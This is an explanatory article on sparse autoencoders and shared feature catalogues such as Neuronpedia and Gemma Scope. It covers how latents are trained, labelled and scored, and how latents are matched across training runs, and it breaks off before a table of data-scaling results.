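# Shared feature dictionaries for interpretability research, and why they change between training runs

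## Sparse autoencoders and the units they learn

A shared feature dictionary is a published set of numbered components from inside a language model, usually with a short description of each, that different research teams can look up and cite. Researchers use it in interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. Most dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few components from a very long list. A dictionary works as a common vocabulary only to the extent that its entries do not depend on chance differences between training runs.

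### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running total for each token, a vector called the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and MLP blocks transform the information at a single token. Both read the residual stream and add their output to it.

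A neuron, which is a single entry of an activation vector, is a poor unit of meaning, although it is the obvious place to look. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. No short description fits it, and changing its value disturbs several unrelated things at once.

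The usual explanation for neurons that respond to odd mixtures of features is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in very small networks. On this account, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Features with nearly perpendicular directions interfere only slightly as long as few are present at once. Each neuron is part of the weighted combinations for many features, so it responds to a mixture of them.

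Superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. In a small example from Bricken and colleagues, one on-off neuron helps predict the next token after four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each with a different continuation. If the neuron fires on A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron, although nothing is in superposition. In some known cases, models also represent something along a curve or in a multi-dimensional region rather than along a single direction. SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are roughly sums of directions, and they return a list of directions whether or not that assumption holds.

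### Encoder, decoder and latent

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list that is mostly zeros, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $n$ entries. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with $M$ rows and $n$ columns, where $M$ is usually many times $n$, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $M$ offsets. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero and leaves none negative, so only a few of the $M$ numbers in $f(x)$ are positive. $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $n$ rows and $M$ columns, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a list of $n$ offsets, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction.

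Each of the $M$ positions is a latent. Latent $i$ owns row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its encoder vector, which governs when it fires and how strongly. It also owns column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector $d_i$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The second equation therefore amounts to

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

The dictionary is the full set of decoder vectors, and $M$ is its width. A latent's index is only its position in the matrix. Reordering the decoder's columns, and the encoder's rows and offsets in the same way, leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

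A latent is a numbered unit of one particular trained SAE. A feature is the concept or pattern that the latent is taken to represent, such as Korean text or a change of direction, and latents in different SAEs may represent the same feature. Whether the model itself is built out of such features is an open question, and Bricken and colleagues declined to take a position on it. Researchers do not always distinguish the two terms. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use "feature" for the SAE's own unit and say so in a footnote. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a large set of SAEs that Google released, use "latent" to keep the two apart. Findings about "features" in papers that follow the first usage are, strictly, findings about latents.

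### The loss and three ways to enforce sparsity

Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets to make a loss as small as possible on average over a great many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the entries of $x$ and $\hat{x}$. In the second term, $S$ measures how far the list $f(x)$ is from sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The two terms conflict because each additional active latent can improve the reconstruction but makes $f(x)$ less sparse.

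A toy case with $n=3$ and $M=5$ shows the pull. All offsets are zero, each latent's encoder vector equals its decoder vector, and the activation vector is $x=(3,\ 1.28,\ 1.54)$. The encoder scores a latent by multiplying $x$ entry by entry with the latent's vector and adding the products. For latent 2, this gives 0 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 1.54 = 2.0.

| Latent | Decoder vector | Raw score | ReLU with offset −0.1 | TopK with k = 2 | JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 |
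|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With latents 1 and 2 active at 3.0 and 2.0, the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01. Activating latent 3 at 0.1 would eliminate the error but increase the number of active latents to three.

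**L1 with ReLU.** Early SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, use the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero. For $S$ they use the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latents' values. This penalty applies to large values as well as to those that should be zero. In the toy case with $\lambda = 0.2$, the values that minimise the loss are 2.9, 1.9 and 0 (an encoder offset of −0.1 produces them). Latent 3 is gone, but the other two have each lost 0.1, so the squared error is 0.03 instead of 0.01. Researchers call this shrinkage. They also usually hold the decoder vectors at length one, because halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder vector would otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

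**TopK.** Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty. Their encoder keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. There is no shrinkage, and the researcher sets the number of active latents (L0) directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. The drawback is that a full stop gets as many latents as a dense technical term. The BatchTopK variant applies the budget to a whole batch of activation vectors, so some can use more latents than others.

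**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own threshold, learned in training. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) pair this with a penalty on the number of active latents, regardless of their size. A tiny shift in a threshold generally doesn't change that number, so ordinary gradient training can't use the penalty to adjust the threshold. They instead estimate the gradient from the scores that fall close to the threshold. JumpReLU and TopK give the same result in the table, but if three latents had scored above 0.5, JumpReLU would have kept all three.

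On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK autoencoders at the same sparsity. This result is not enough to choose between them, because Barez and colleagues note that such gains do not reliably carry over to practical tasks.

The common yardstick for reconstruction is explained variance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, define it as

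$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a collection of tokens and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than returning the mean every time. A high value says little about whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly, by keeping a separate entry for every possible vector, and would be of no interest at all.

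Small reconstruction errors can also grow later in the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more forgiving scale, where 0% is as bad as removing the activations entirely.

### Choices made before training

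The researcher must make many choices that the loss does not determine. One is where to take activations from, since each SAE is trained on activations from one place in one model. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of the Gemma 3 models: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP block.

Researchers also choose a dictionary's width, which is its number of latents. Gemma Scope 2 offers dictionaries with about 16,000 to about a million latents, and Bricken and colleagues decomposed a single layer of 512 neurons into as few as 512 and as many as 131,072. The loss does not determine a correct number. The nominal width can also overstate how many latents are in use, because some stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of latents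 died when they took no countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE when they did.

The target sparsity of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs is between 10 and 150 active latents per token, depending on the release. McDougall and colleagues trained them on activations from the same kind of text used to pretrain Gemma 3 and, for the instruction-tuned versions of the model, continued training on chat conversations. The training text affects which latents the dictionary contains. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 latents from the earlier Gemma Scope release and found that many concerned programming code, which they attributed to the training data.

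The seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights. Unlike with the other choices, nobody has a reason to prefer one value to another. In Gemma Scope 2, the decoder vectors start as random directions of length one, the encoder starts as a copy of them, and training then changes both. For some of its SAEs, the release includes versions trained with extra seeds, at a single combination of width and sparsity.

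### How latents get their labels

Training produces thousands of latents identified only by number. There are too many for a researcher to label by reading examples, so a language model usually writes the labels. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues is typical. Public databases display the labels beside the latents.

1. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires.
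2. For each latent they pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it is active, put delimiters around the tokens on which it fires, and note how strongly.
3. They show the excerpts to a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and ask for a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
4. A scoring model receives the description together with other excerpts, and has to work out from the description where the latent fires.

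In the worked example, the excerpts include "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The label depends on which excerpts are chosen in the second step. Labels written from only the strongest activations are concise but miss the weaker cases, while labels written from the whole range can be too broad to be informative.

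In simulation, the older form of scoring, the scoring model predicts the latent's value at every token, and the predictions are correlated with the actual values. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer sees unmarked excerpts and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones on which the latent fired. A label that names the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B at $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, against $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. They also had people rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, at 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59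 for detection.

A detection score is often plain accuracy, the share of texts the scorer gets right, so it depends on the mix of active and inactive texts. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, scores each label on 10 random texts, 2 with the highest activations and 2 sampled with a preference for high activation. If none of the random texts activates the latent, a scorer that always answers "no" gets 10 of 14 right, or 71%. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a test set with 2 random texts and 12 active ones, where a scorer that always answers "yes" gets 86%. Detection scores from the two test sets are therefore not directly comparable. Balanced accuracy corrects for the mix by averaging the success rates on active and inactive texts, which gives both of these scorers 50%.

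Balanced accuracy does not correct for excerpts that reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents of the small model GPT-2, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Most of the active excerpts had been cut so that the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. The paper found little evidence that the language models had used the shortcut.

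## What a shared feature catalogue contains and how researchers use it

Research groups often study the same open model at the same time, and to divide the work they have to agree on what its parts are. The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are usually easier to describe than neurons, many of which are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neurons would be the simplest choice, because every copy of a model has the same ones in the same order and a layer and a number identify each one, but SAE latents also come as a numbered list. A group can choose a range of latents to study, look up whether anyone has already examined a particular one, and cite it in a paper so that others can test the claim.

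A common name for a latent matters most when researchers test each other's claims. Suppose one group reports that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has a latent for family relations. A second group trains its own SAE and finds two latents that might fit, or none. It cannot tell whether it has refuted the claim or is looking at something else. If the first group had published its SAE, along with the model's name and the latent's number, the second could test the same latent on new text and perhaps discover that it also fires on words for colleagues. A catalogue is a published dictionary that identifies each latent this way and includes labels and example texts.

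### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, the website that stores the latents in Chen's study of label tests, hosts catalogues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, EleutherAI, and various academic groups and individuals. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it soon became a role-playing game. Players looked at the texts on which a neuron fired and wrote an explanation, which a language model scored. They contributed more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

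Lin knew the scores had a weakness. If a neuron fired on "cat" only after the name of a color, the explanation "the word 'cat'" would often score higher than the more accurate one, because the scorer made little use of context.

In early 2024 Lin closed the game. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, took over the general direction, and the two rebuilt the site for researchers studying SAE latents. They followed the example of biology, where laboratories share databases of genomes, proteins and traits, and hoped that collecting results from many groups in one place would similarly help research on neural networks. They expected much of what they built to go out of date, and planned to drop tools once the research had moved on.

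When Lin made Neuronpedia's code open source in March 2025, the database covered 11 models, with more than 60 million latents and other concepts and more than 50 million labels. A group can now run its own public or private copy of the site, load its own dictionaries, and export the data for others. In autumn 2026 Neuronpedia listed 40 models and over five terabytes of data. Visitors can search 50 million latents and other vectors by the meaning of their labels, or enter a text and see which latents respond most strongly. They can also steer a model by changing its activations along a latent's direction while it writes, and see how the output changes.

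The site no longer covers only SAEs. Lin has returned to neurons on a larger scale. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* puts the count at 8.6 million neurons in 10 models, and in November 2026 the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 1.3 million community explanations of neurons. The site also has pages for attention heads and for newer methods, such as natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into ordinary English without a numbered list of latents.

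### One entry taken apart

Every latent on the site has its own page. The format of its address, from Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, part of the documentation, is

`[MODEL_ID]@[SAE_ID]:[FEATURE_INDEX]`

The middle part usually combines the layer, a short description and the author. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the example `GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB`, which is Joseph Bloom's SAE for the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. Bloom trained one for each of the model's 12 layers, and the site groups them as a set. One or more sets make up a release, which usually accompanies a paper.

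The address `GEMMA-2-2B@22-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K:4536` refers to latent 4536 of a residual-stream SAE at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia shows three labels for it, each from a different language model: "references to silicon or silicate compounds", "'Si' followed by a word", and a list of instances that includes silica and Siaya (a Kenyan town). The site scores some labels out of 100. Users can vote on labels and add their own.

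The entry also lists, below the labels, the tokens that the latent's decoder vector makes more or less likely to come next. For this latent, "carbide" is second from the top, which fits silicon, but most of the other tokens look unrelated. The list can be far more informative. On Neuronpedia, the top ten tokens for latent 76 of a dictionary at layer 24 of the same model are all forms of "release".

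The silicon latent fires on 0.126% of tokens, or roughly one in 800. A typical page also shows the top activations, which are the excerpts where the latent fired most strongly. Visitors can enter their own text to see whether the latent fires on it. They can also leave comments, bookmark the latent or add it to a list with a description. Nobody had commented on the silicon latent or added it to a list. Programs can fetch a page's contents through the site's API, which is useful for anyone who needs thousands of latents.

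The page also includes a configuration, which identifies the file that holds the SAE's weights and the text that produced the examples (here 36,864 excerpts of 128 tokens). Anyone who wants to repeat a result needs the configuration because the address doesn't specify the SAE's sparsity. Google released several SAEs for the same layer and width that differ only in how many latents are active per token. For example, the configuration on Neuronpedia confirms that the address `22-gemmascope-2-res-16k` belongs to the version with medium sparsity. Someone who looked up latent 193 in the sparser version would find a different latent.

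### The dictionaries behind the entries

The first dictionaries for very large models were of limited use to outsiders. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, about twice as many as OpenAI's for GPT-4, but that each company covered only one layer of a proprietary model. Other groups cannot test claims about these latents because they cannot run new text through the models and read the activations. The releases on Neuronpedia are mostly for open models and usually cover every layer.

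| Release | Models | Layers | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | all | 16K to 1M |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | all 32 | 32K and 128K |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | all | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers of each model |

Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*. Llama Scope (He et al.), from a team mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, contains 256 dictionaries, with two widths at each of four places in each of 32 layers. The dictionaries at three of these places are ordinary SAEs, and those at the fourth are transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of an MLP block from its input, so that researchers can follow what the block computes.

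Gemma Scope 2 offers far more choice for a single model. For the residual stream at each of four selected layers, McDougall and colleagues list four widths and three levels of sparsity. That makes twelve dictionaries for the same set of activations, not counting the extra seeds. Google generally recommends a width of 64K or 256K and medium sparsity on *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for the Gemma 3 4B dictionaries.

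None of the releases includes a figure for what it cost to produce, but some of the requirements are known. Training needs activations from an enormous amount of text. Storing them for one billion tokens, from all layers of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, takes more than 130 terabytes, according to *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint post by five organisations. Most groups instead keep a small store that they constantly refill. Dictionaries that span several layers are more demanding, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues say that full suites take a lot of resources compared with simpler tools such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect one chosen concept. Sparing others redundant training was one reason He and colleagues released their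 suite.

McDougall and colleagues saved training time on the instruction-tuned models by reusing the SAEs of the pretrained ones, which also makes the two dictionaries directly comparable. This is an exception, since dictionaries from separate releases normally start from unrelated random weights.

Each new model needs its own dictionaries. Neuronpedia's 2026 additions include Alibaba's Qwen Scope and SAEs that David Chanin trained for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

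### A paper that cites latents by address

A May 2026 study of abstract words used the catalogue in the way its founders intended. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) examined whether language models connect words such as "justice" to sensation, emotion and social life as people do. They had 21 models list whatever a word brought to mind. The models gave more word associations than people and fewer emotions and inner states, and the best model's pattern correlated with the human one at only 0.37. When the researchers asked directly for ratings, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion, the models came much closer to people. This raised the question of whether the models already had the information internally.

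Chlapanis and colleagues used the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for Gemma 3 4B and 12B to look for latents that track human ratings of nouns. They started from 426 nouns in four categories and had another language model write ten sentences ending in each noun. They then removed the noun, ran the rest of the sentence through Gemma and recorded which latents were active just before the missing word. A latent became a candidate if its median activation was above zero for at least five nouns in the same category. Finally, they measured how well each candidate's activation correlated with human ratings of a separate set of nouns. For most of the rated dimensions, the best latents had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

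The paper links to five latents on Neuronpedia. In the site's address format they are:

| Dimension | Address | Label in the paper | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | `gemma-3-4b-it@22-gemmascope-2-res-16k:193` | Edible foods and gustatory/oral content | 0.575 |
| Self-motion | `gemma-3-4b-it@29-gemmascope-2-res-16k:132` | Forceful or momentous events and qualities | 0.426 |
| Internal | `gemma-3-4b-it@29-gemmascope-2-res-16k:472` | Emotional and motivational states across positive and negative affect | 0.647 |
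| Social | `gemma-3-4b-it@22-gemmascope-2-res-16k:166` | Family and kinship relations | 0.375 |
| Time | `gemma-3-4b-it@29-gemmascope-2-res-16k:733` | Value-laden outcomes, advantages and setbacks | 0.373 |

These are often not the best latents the researchers found. Neuronpedia hosted only four layers of the model, and many of the highest correlations were in other layers, so the researchers cited the best latents that readers could look up. They also used their own labels, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from activations on the study's data. Neuronpedia did not have a label for every latent. For example, its page for latent 194, next to the sensory latent in the same dictionary, had no label in 2025.

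A sceptical reader can still use the addresses to open the five pages and try other sentences. The table alone shows that the "sensory" latent is about food and the "social" one about relatives, both much narrower than the dimensions they stand for, and that the "time" latent has no obvious connection with time. Chlapanis and colleagues checked the top activations and found that the latents mostly fired on words from the right dimension but also on some outside it. They also steered Gemma 3 4B with the best latent for each of five broader dimensions. The share of answers in the target category rose every time, by 14.7% for the social latent but only 1.7% for the magnitude latent. They treat this as a sanity check and the whole SAE analysis as exploratory.

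### Dividing the work between organisations

The clearest example of several organisations dividing up work around Neuronpedia dates from August 2025, when researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published the joint post on circuits. The post covers attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how latents influence one another and the final output while a model processes one prompt. The latents in these graphs come from transcoders. Anthropic had released the software for making the graphs in May, with an interface on Neuronpedia, as described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). By August, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site.

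One of the graphs shows Gemma 2 2B completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Latents for Texas become active first, then latents that promote the answer "Austin", and a shortcut also runs straight from Dallas to Austin. Such a graph is a hypothesis that steering can test. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports that when researchers suppressed the Texas latents, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. When they added a California latent, it answered "Sacramento".

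Four teams divided the development and testing of eleven types of transcoder to avoid duplicate effort. Every type they trained produced a new list of latents, so the project added dictionaries. The groups compared findings about models mostly in words. Several had independently rebuilt the graph software and reproduced many of the original results, meaning they found similar chains of steps. Such agreement does not require the numbering of latents to match, and it can be only approximate. Goodfire's account of how GPT-2 picks a year later than a given one differed somewhat from an earlier analysis, partly because some of the transcoder latents responded only to very narrow ranges of input.

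Documented cases of organisations, or teams of automated agents, splitting up the latents of one dictionary are hard to find. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether language model agents could run the full cycle of proposing and testing a mechanism. The closest example is labelling, where players of the original game each took some of GPT-2's neurons and their explanations went into one database. The players hardly had to coordinate, because a label for one neuron does not depend on the label for another. Retraining an SAE also does not renumber a model's neurons. Tools for closer cooperation are only starting to appear. In April 2026 Neuronpedia announced two that its users had built, one for viewing latents side by side and one for replicating interpretability papers.

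### The argument for a common catalogue

The reasoning behind these efforts is seldom written out in full, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Groups that work in parallel need common names for the parts of a model.
2. The latents of an SAE supply such names.
3. A name keeps its meaning when somebody retrains or enlarges the dictionary.
4. Findings from different groups therefore accumulate.

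He and colleagues state the first premise almost directly when they hope that open dictionaries will become a "common language" for the field. The circuits project is some evidence against it, since five organisations cooperated without settling on a single dictionary. A group can also publish a vector without a name. Anyone with the same model can then test that direction at the same layer, whichever SAE it came from, and Neuronpedia accepts custom vectors for this purpose. But the vector doesn't include what others have learned about the direction, so researchers still need an index of some kind to find that out. The premise therefore holds, but mainly for claims about particular parts.

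The second premise is only partly true. An SAE has latents for the features it captures, and McDougall and colleagues list the features that narrower SAEs miss as an open problem. They add that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that a model may represent something even if the dictionary has no latent for it.

Some findings also do not fit into a single catalogue entry. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Transcoders break this helix into many latents, each covering certain combinations of numbers, much like the cells of a printed addition table, so no single entry would represent the helix. The catalogue can still name the many findings that concern one latent or a few.

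Researchers who share one frozen dictionary do not need the third premise. Latent 193 of the Gemma 3 dictionary in the table above will have the same encoder and decoder vectors as long as the file exists, so ten groups can add to what is known about it. The premise becomes necessary when groups use different dictionaries, which soon happens because some want a wider one or another level of sparsity, or want to use a better training method. Names could plausibly survive such changes. If a feature is really part of the model, any good SAE trained on that model ought to find it again, and whatever researchers learned about the old latent would apply to the new one.

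A latent's address identifies it only within one trained SAE. Neuronpedia hosts two catalogues for Llama 3.1 8B, one from He and colleagues and one from EleutherAI. Latent 5,000 in a dictionary from the first catalogue has only its number in common with latent 5,000 in a dictionary from the second. If both dictionaries contain a latent for silicon compounds, the two will almost certainly have different numbers and may have different labels. To match them, a researcher has to compare their vectors, or the texts on which they fire, and decide how similar they must be to count as the same feature.

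## How to tell whether two dictionaries contain the same feature

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so even two training runs that learned exactly the same decoder vectors would almost certainly list them in different orders. Any comparison first needs a rule for pairing latents without using their indices. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, wanted a rule under which an SAE and a shuffled copy of it count as having the same features.

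If two runs started from the same weights, a shared index can be evidence that two latents represent the same feature, because a latent may stay close to its starting direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope release started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used that release in 2024 to match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, and their good results probably depended on the shared seed.

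The usual measure of how alike two latents are is the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. Both dictionaries must be trained on activations from the same place in the same model, because otherwise their vectors lie in different spaces. Comparing two separately trained models requires other methods.

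### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

Suppose dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The simplest rule pairs each latent of A with its nearest neighbour in B, the latent with the highest cosine:

$$m_i=\max_j\,\cos(d_i^A,d_j^B)$$

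The average of the $m_i$ is the mean maximum cosine similarity. Here the maxima are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, so the mean is 0.82, and two of the three latents exceed 0.7, a common threshold for a match. But A1 and A2 both match B1, and no latent in A closely resembles B2. The mean also depends on which dictionary's latents are being matched. For B1, B2 and B3, the maximum similarities to latents in A are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.60, so the mean is 0.65.

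One-to-one matching allows each latent only one partner. Among all possible pairings $\pi$, it picks the one with the highest average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos\!\left(d_i^A,\,d_{\pi(i)}^B\right)$$

Three latents in each dictionary can be paired in six ways. The best pairing is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 1.95 and a mean of 0.65, and only one latent in it is above 0.7. Swapping B1 and B2 lowers the total to 1.60. Trying every pairing is impossible for 16,384 latents, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of latents.

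The right result depends on the question. A1 and A2 are both so close to B1 that their cosine with each other must be at least 0.72, so A has two similar latents where B has one. The nearest neighbour is the right test of whether the direction of A2 occurs in B. To test whether B could replace A entry by entry, one-to-one matching is better because it exposes the missing second latent.

On real dictionaries, the choice of matching rule matters much less. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm matched most latents to their nearest neighbour, and that the exceptions were latents whose nearest neighbour was already matched to another latent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the latents with a match under at least one of the two rules had a match under both.

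### Scores for two runs and for many

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a single score for two dictionaries of equal width, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B)=\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\cos\!\left(d_i^A,\,d_{\pi(i)}^B\right)\right|$$

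This is the one-to-one average with the signs removed, so the example above scores 0.65 again. With more than two runs, they average the score over all pairs. The largest case they computed, with 65,536 latents, took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor. Removing the signs is standard in the mathematics of dictionary learning, where a component and its negative are interchangeable. It fits SAEs less well because a latent's value is never negative. Two latents with opposite decoder vectors therefore push the reconstruction in opposite directions, yet they would count as a perfect match.

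On artificial data, Song and colleagues knew the true directions, so they could compare each dictionary with them as well as with other runs. When the SAEs had as many latents as there were true features, agreement between runs (PW-MCC) closely tracked recovery of the true features throughout training. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the match with the true features was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77, because several latents matched the same true feature about equally well. A low PW-MCC therefore doesn't prove that the SAEs missed something. Song and colleagues recommend separate tests of whether the latents describe the model's computation correctly, because a high PW-MCC doesn't prove that they do.

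An average also leaves open which latents are reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues give each latent its own score, the reappearance rate. They train one SAE as the anchor and $N$ others with different seeds, and count the runs in which the anchor's latent has a sufficiently close nearest neighbour:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j\,\cos\!\left(d_i^{(0)},\,d_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right\}$$

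The term in the sum is 1 if run $k$ contains a match and 0 if it does not. A latent is stable if the rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In the main experiment, with 95 comparison runs, this means at least 91 matches or at most 4. This many runs take a lot of compute, but a single comparison gives only a yes or a no for each latent. With 95 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.05 for a latent whose true rate is 0.5. Matching by nearest neighbour reduces the compute needed, since the Hungarian algorithm would have to run 95 times for every anchor.

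### What a threshold hides

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule, which also takes the encoder vectors into account. In their SAEs the two halves start out as copies of each other, but training can pull them apart. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder vectors $d$ and once on the encoder vectors $e$. Latent $i$ of A and latent $j$ of B represent a shared feature only if

$$\pi_{\text{dec}}(i)=\pi_{\text{enc}}(i)=j,\qquad \cos(d_i^A,d_j^B)\ge 0.7,\qquad \cos(e_i^A,e_j^B)\ge 0.7.$$

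The overlap figures for real models depend on this definition. For two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, the cosines formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. The average cosine was 0.72 where both matchings gave the same partner and 0.33 where they did not. A cutoff between the clusters is reasonable because moving it slightly reclassifies few latents.

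The clusters need not be there in every comparison. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on small amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. These are their figures for BatchTopK SAEs:
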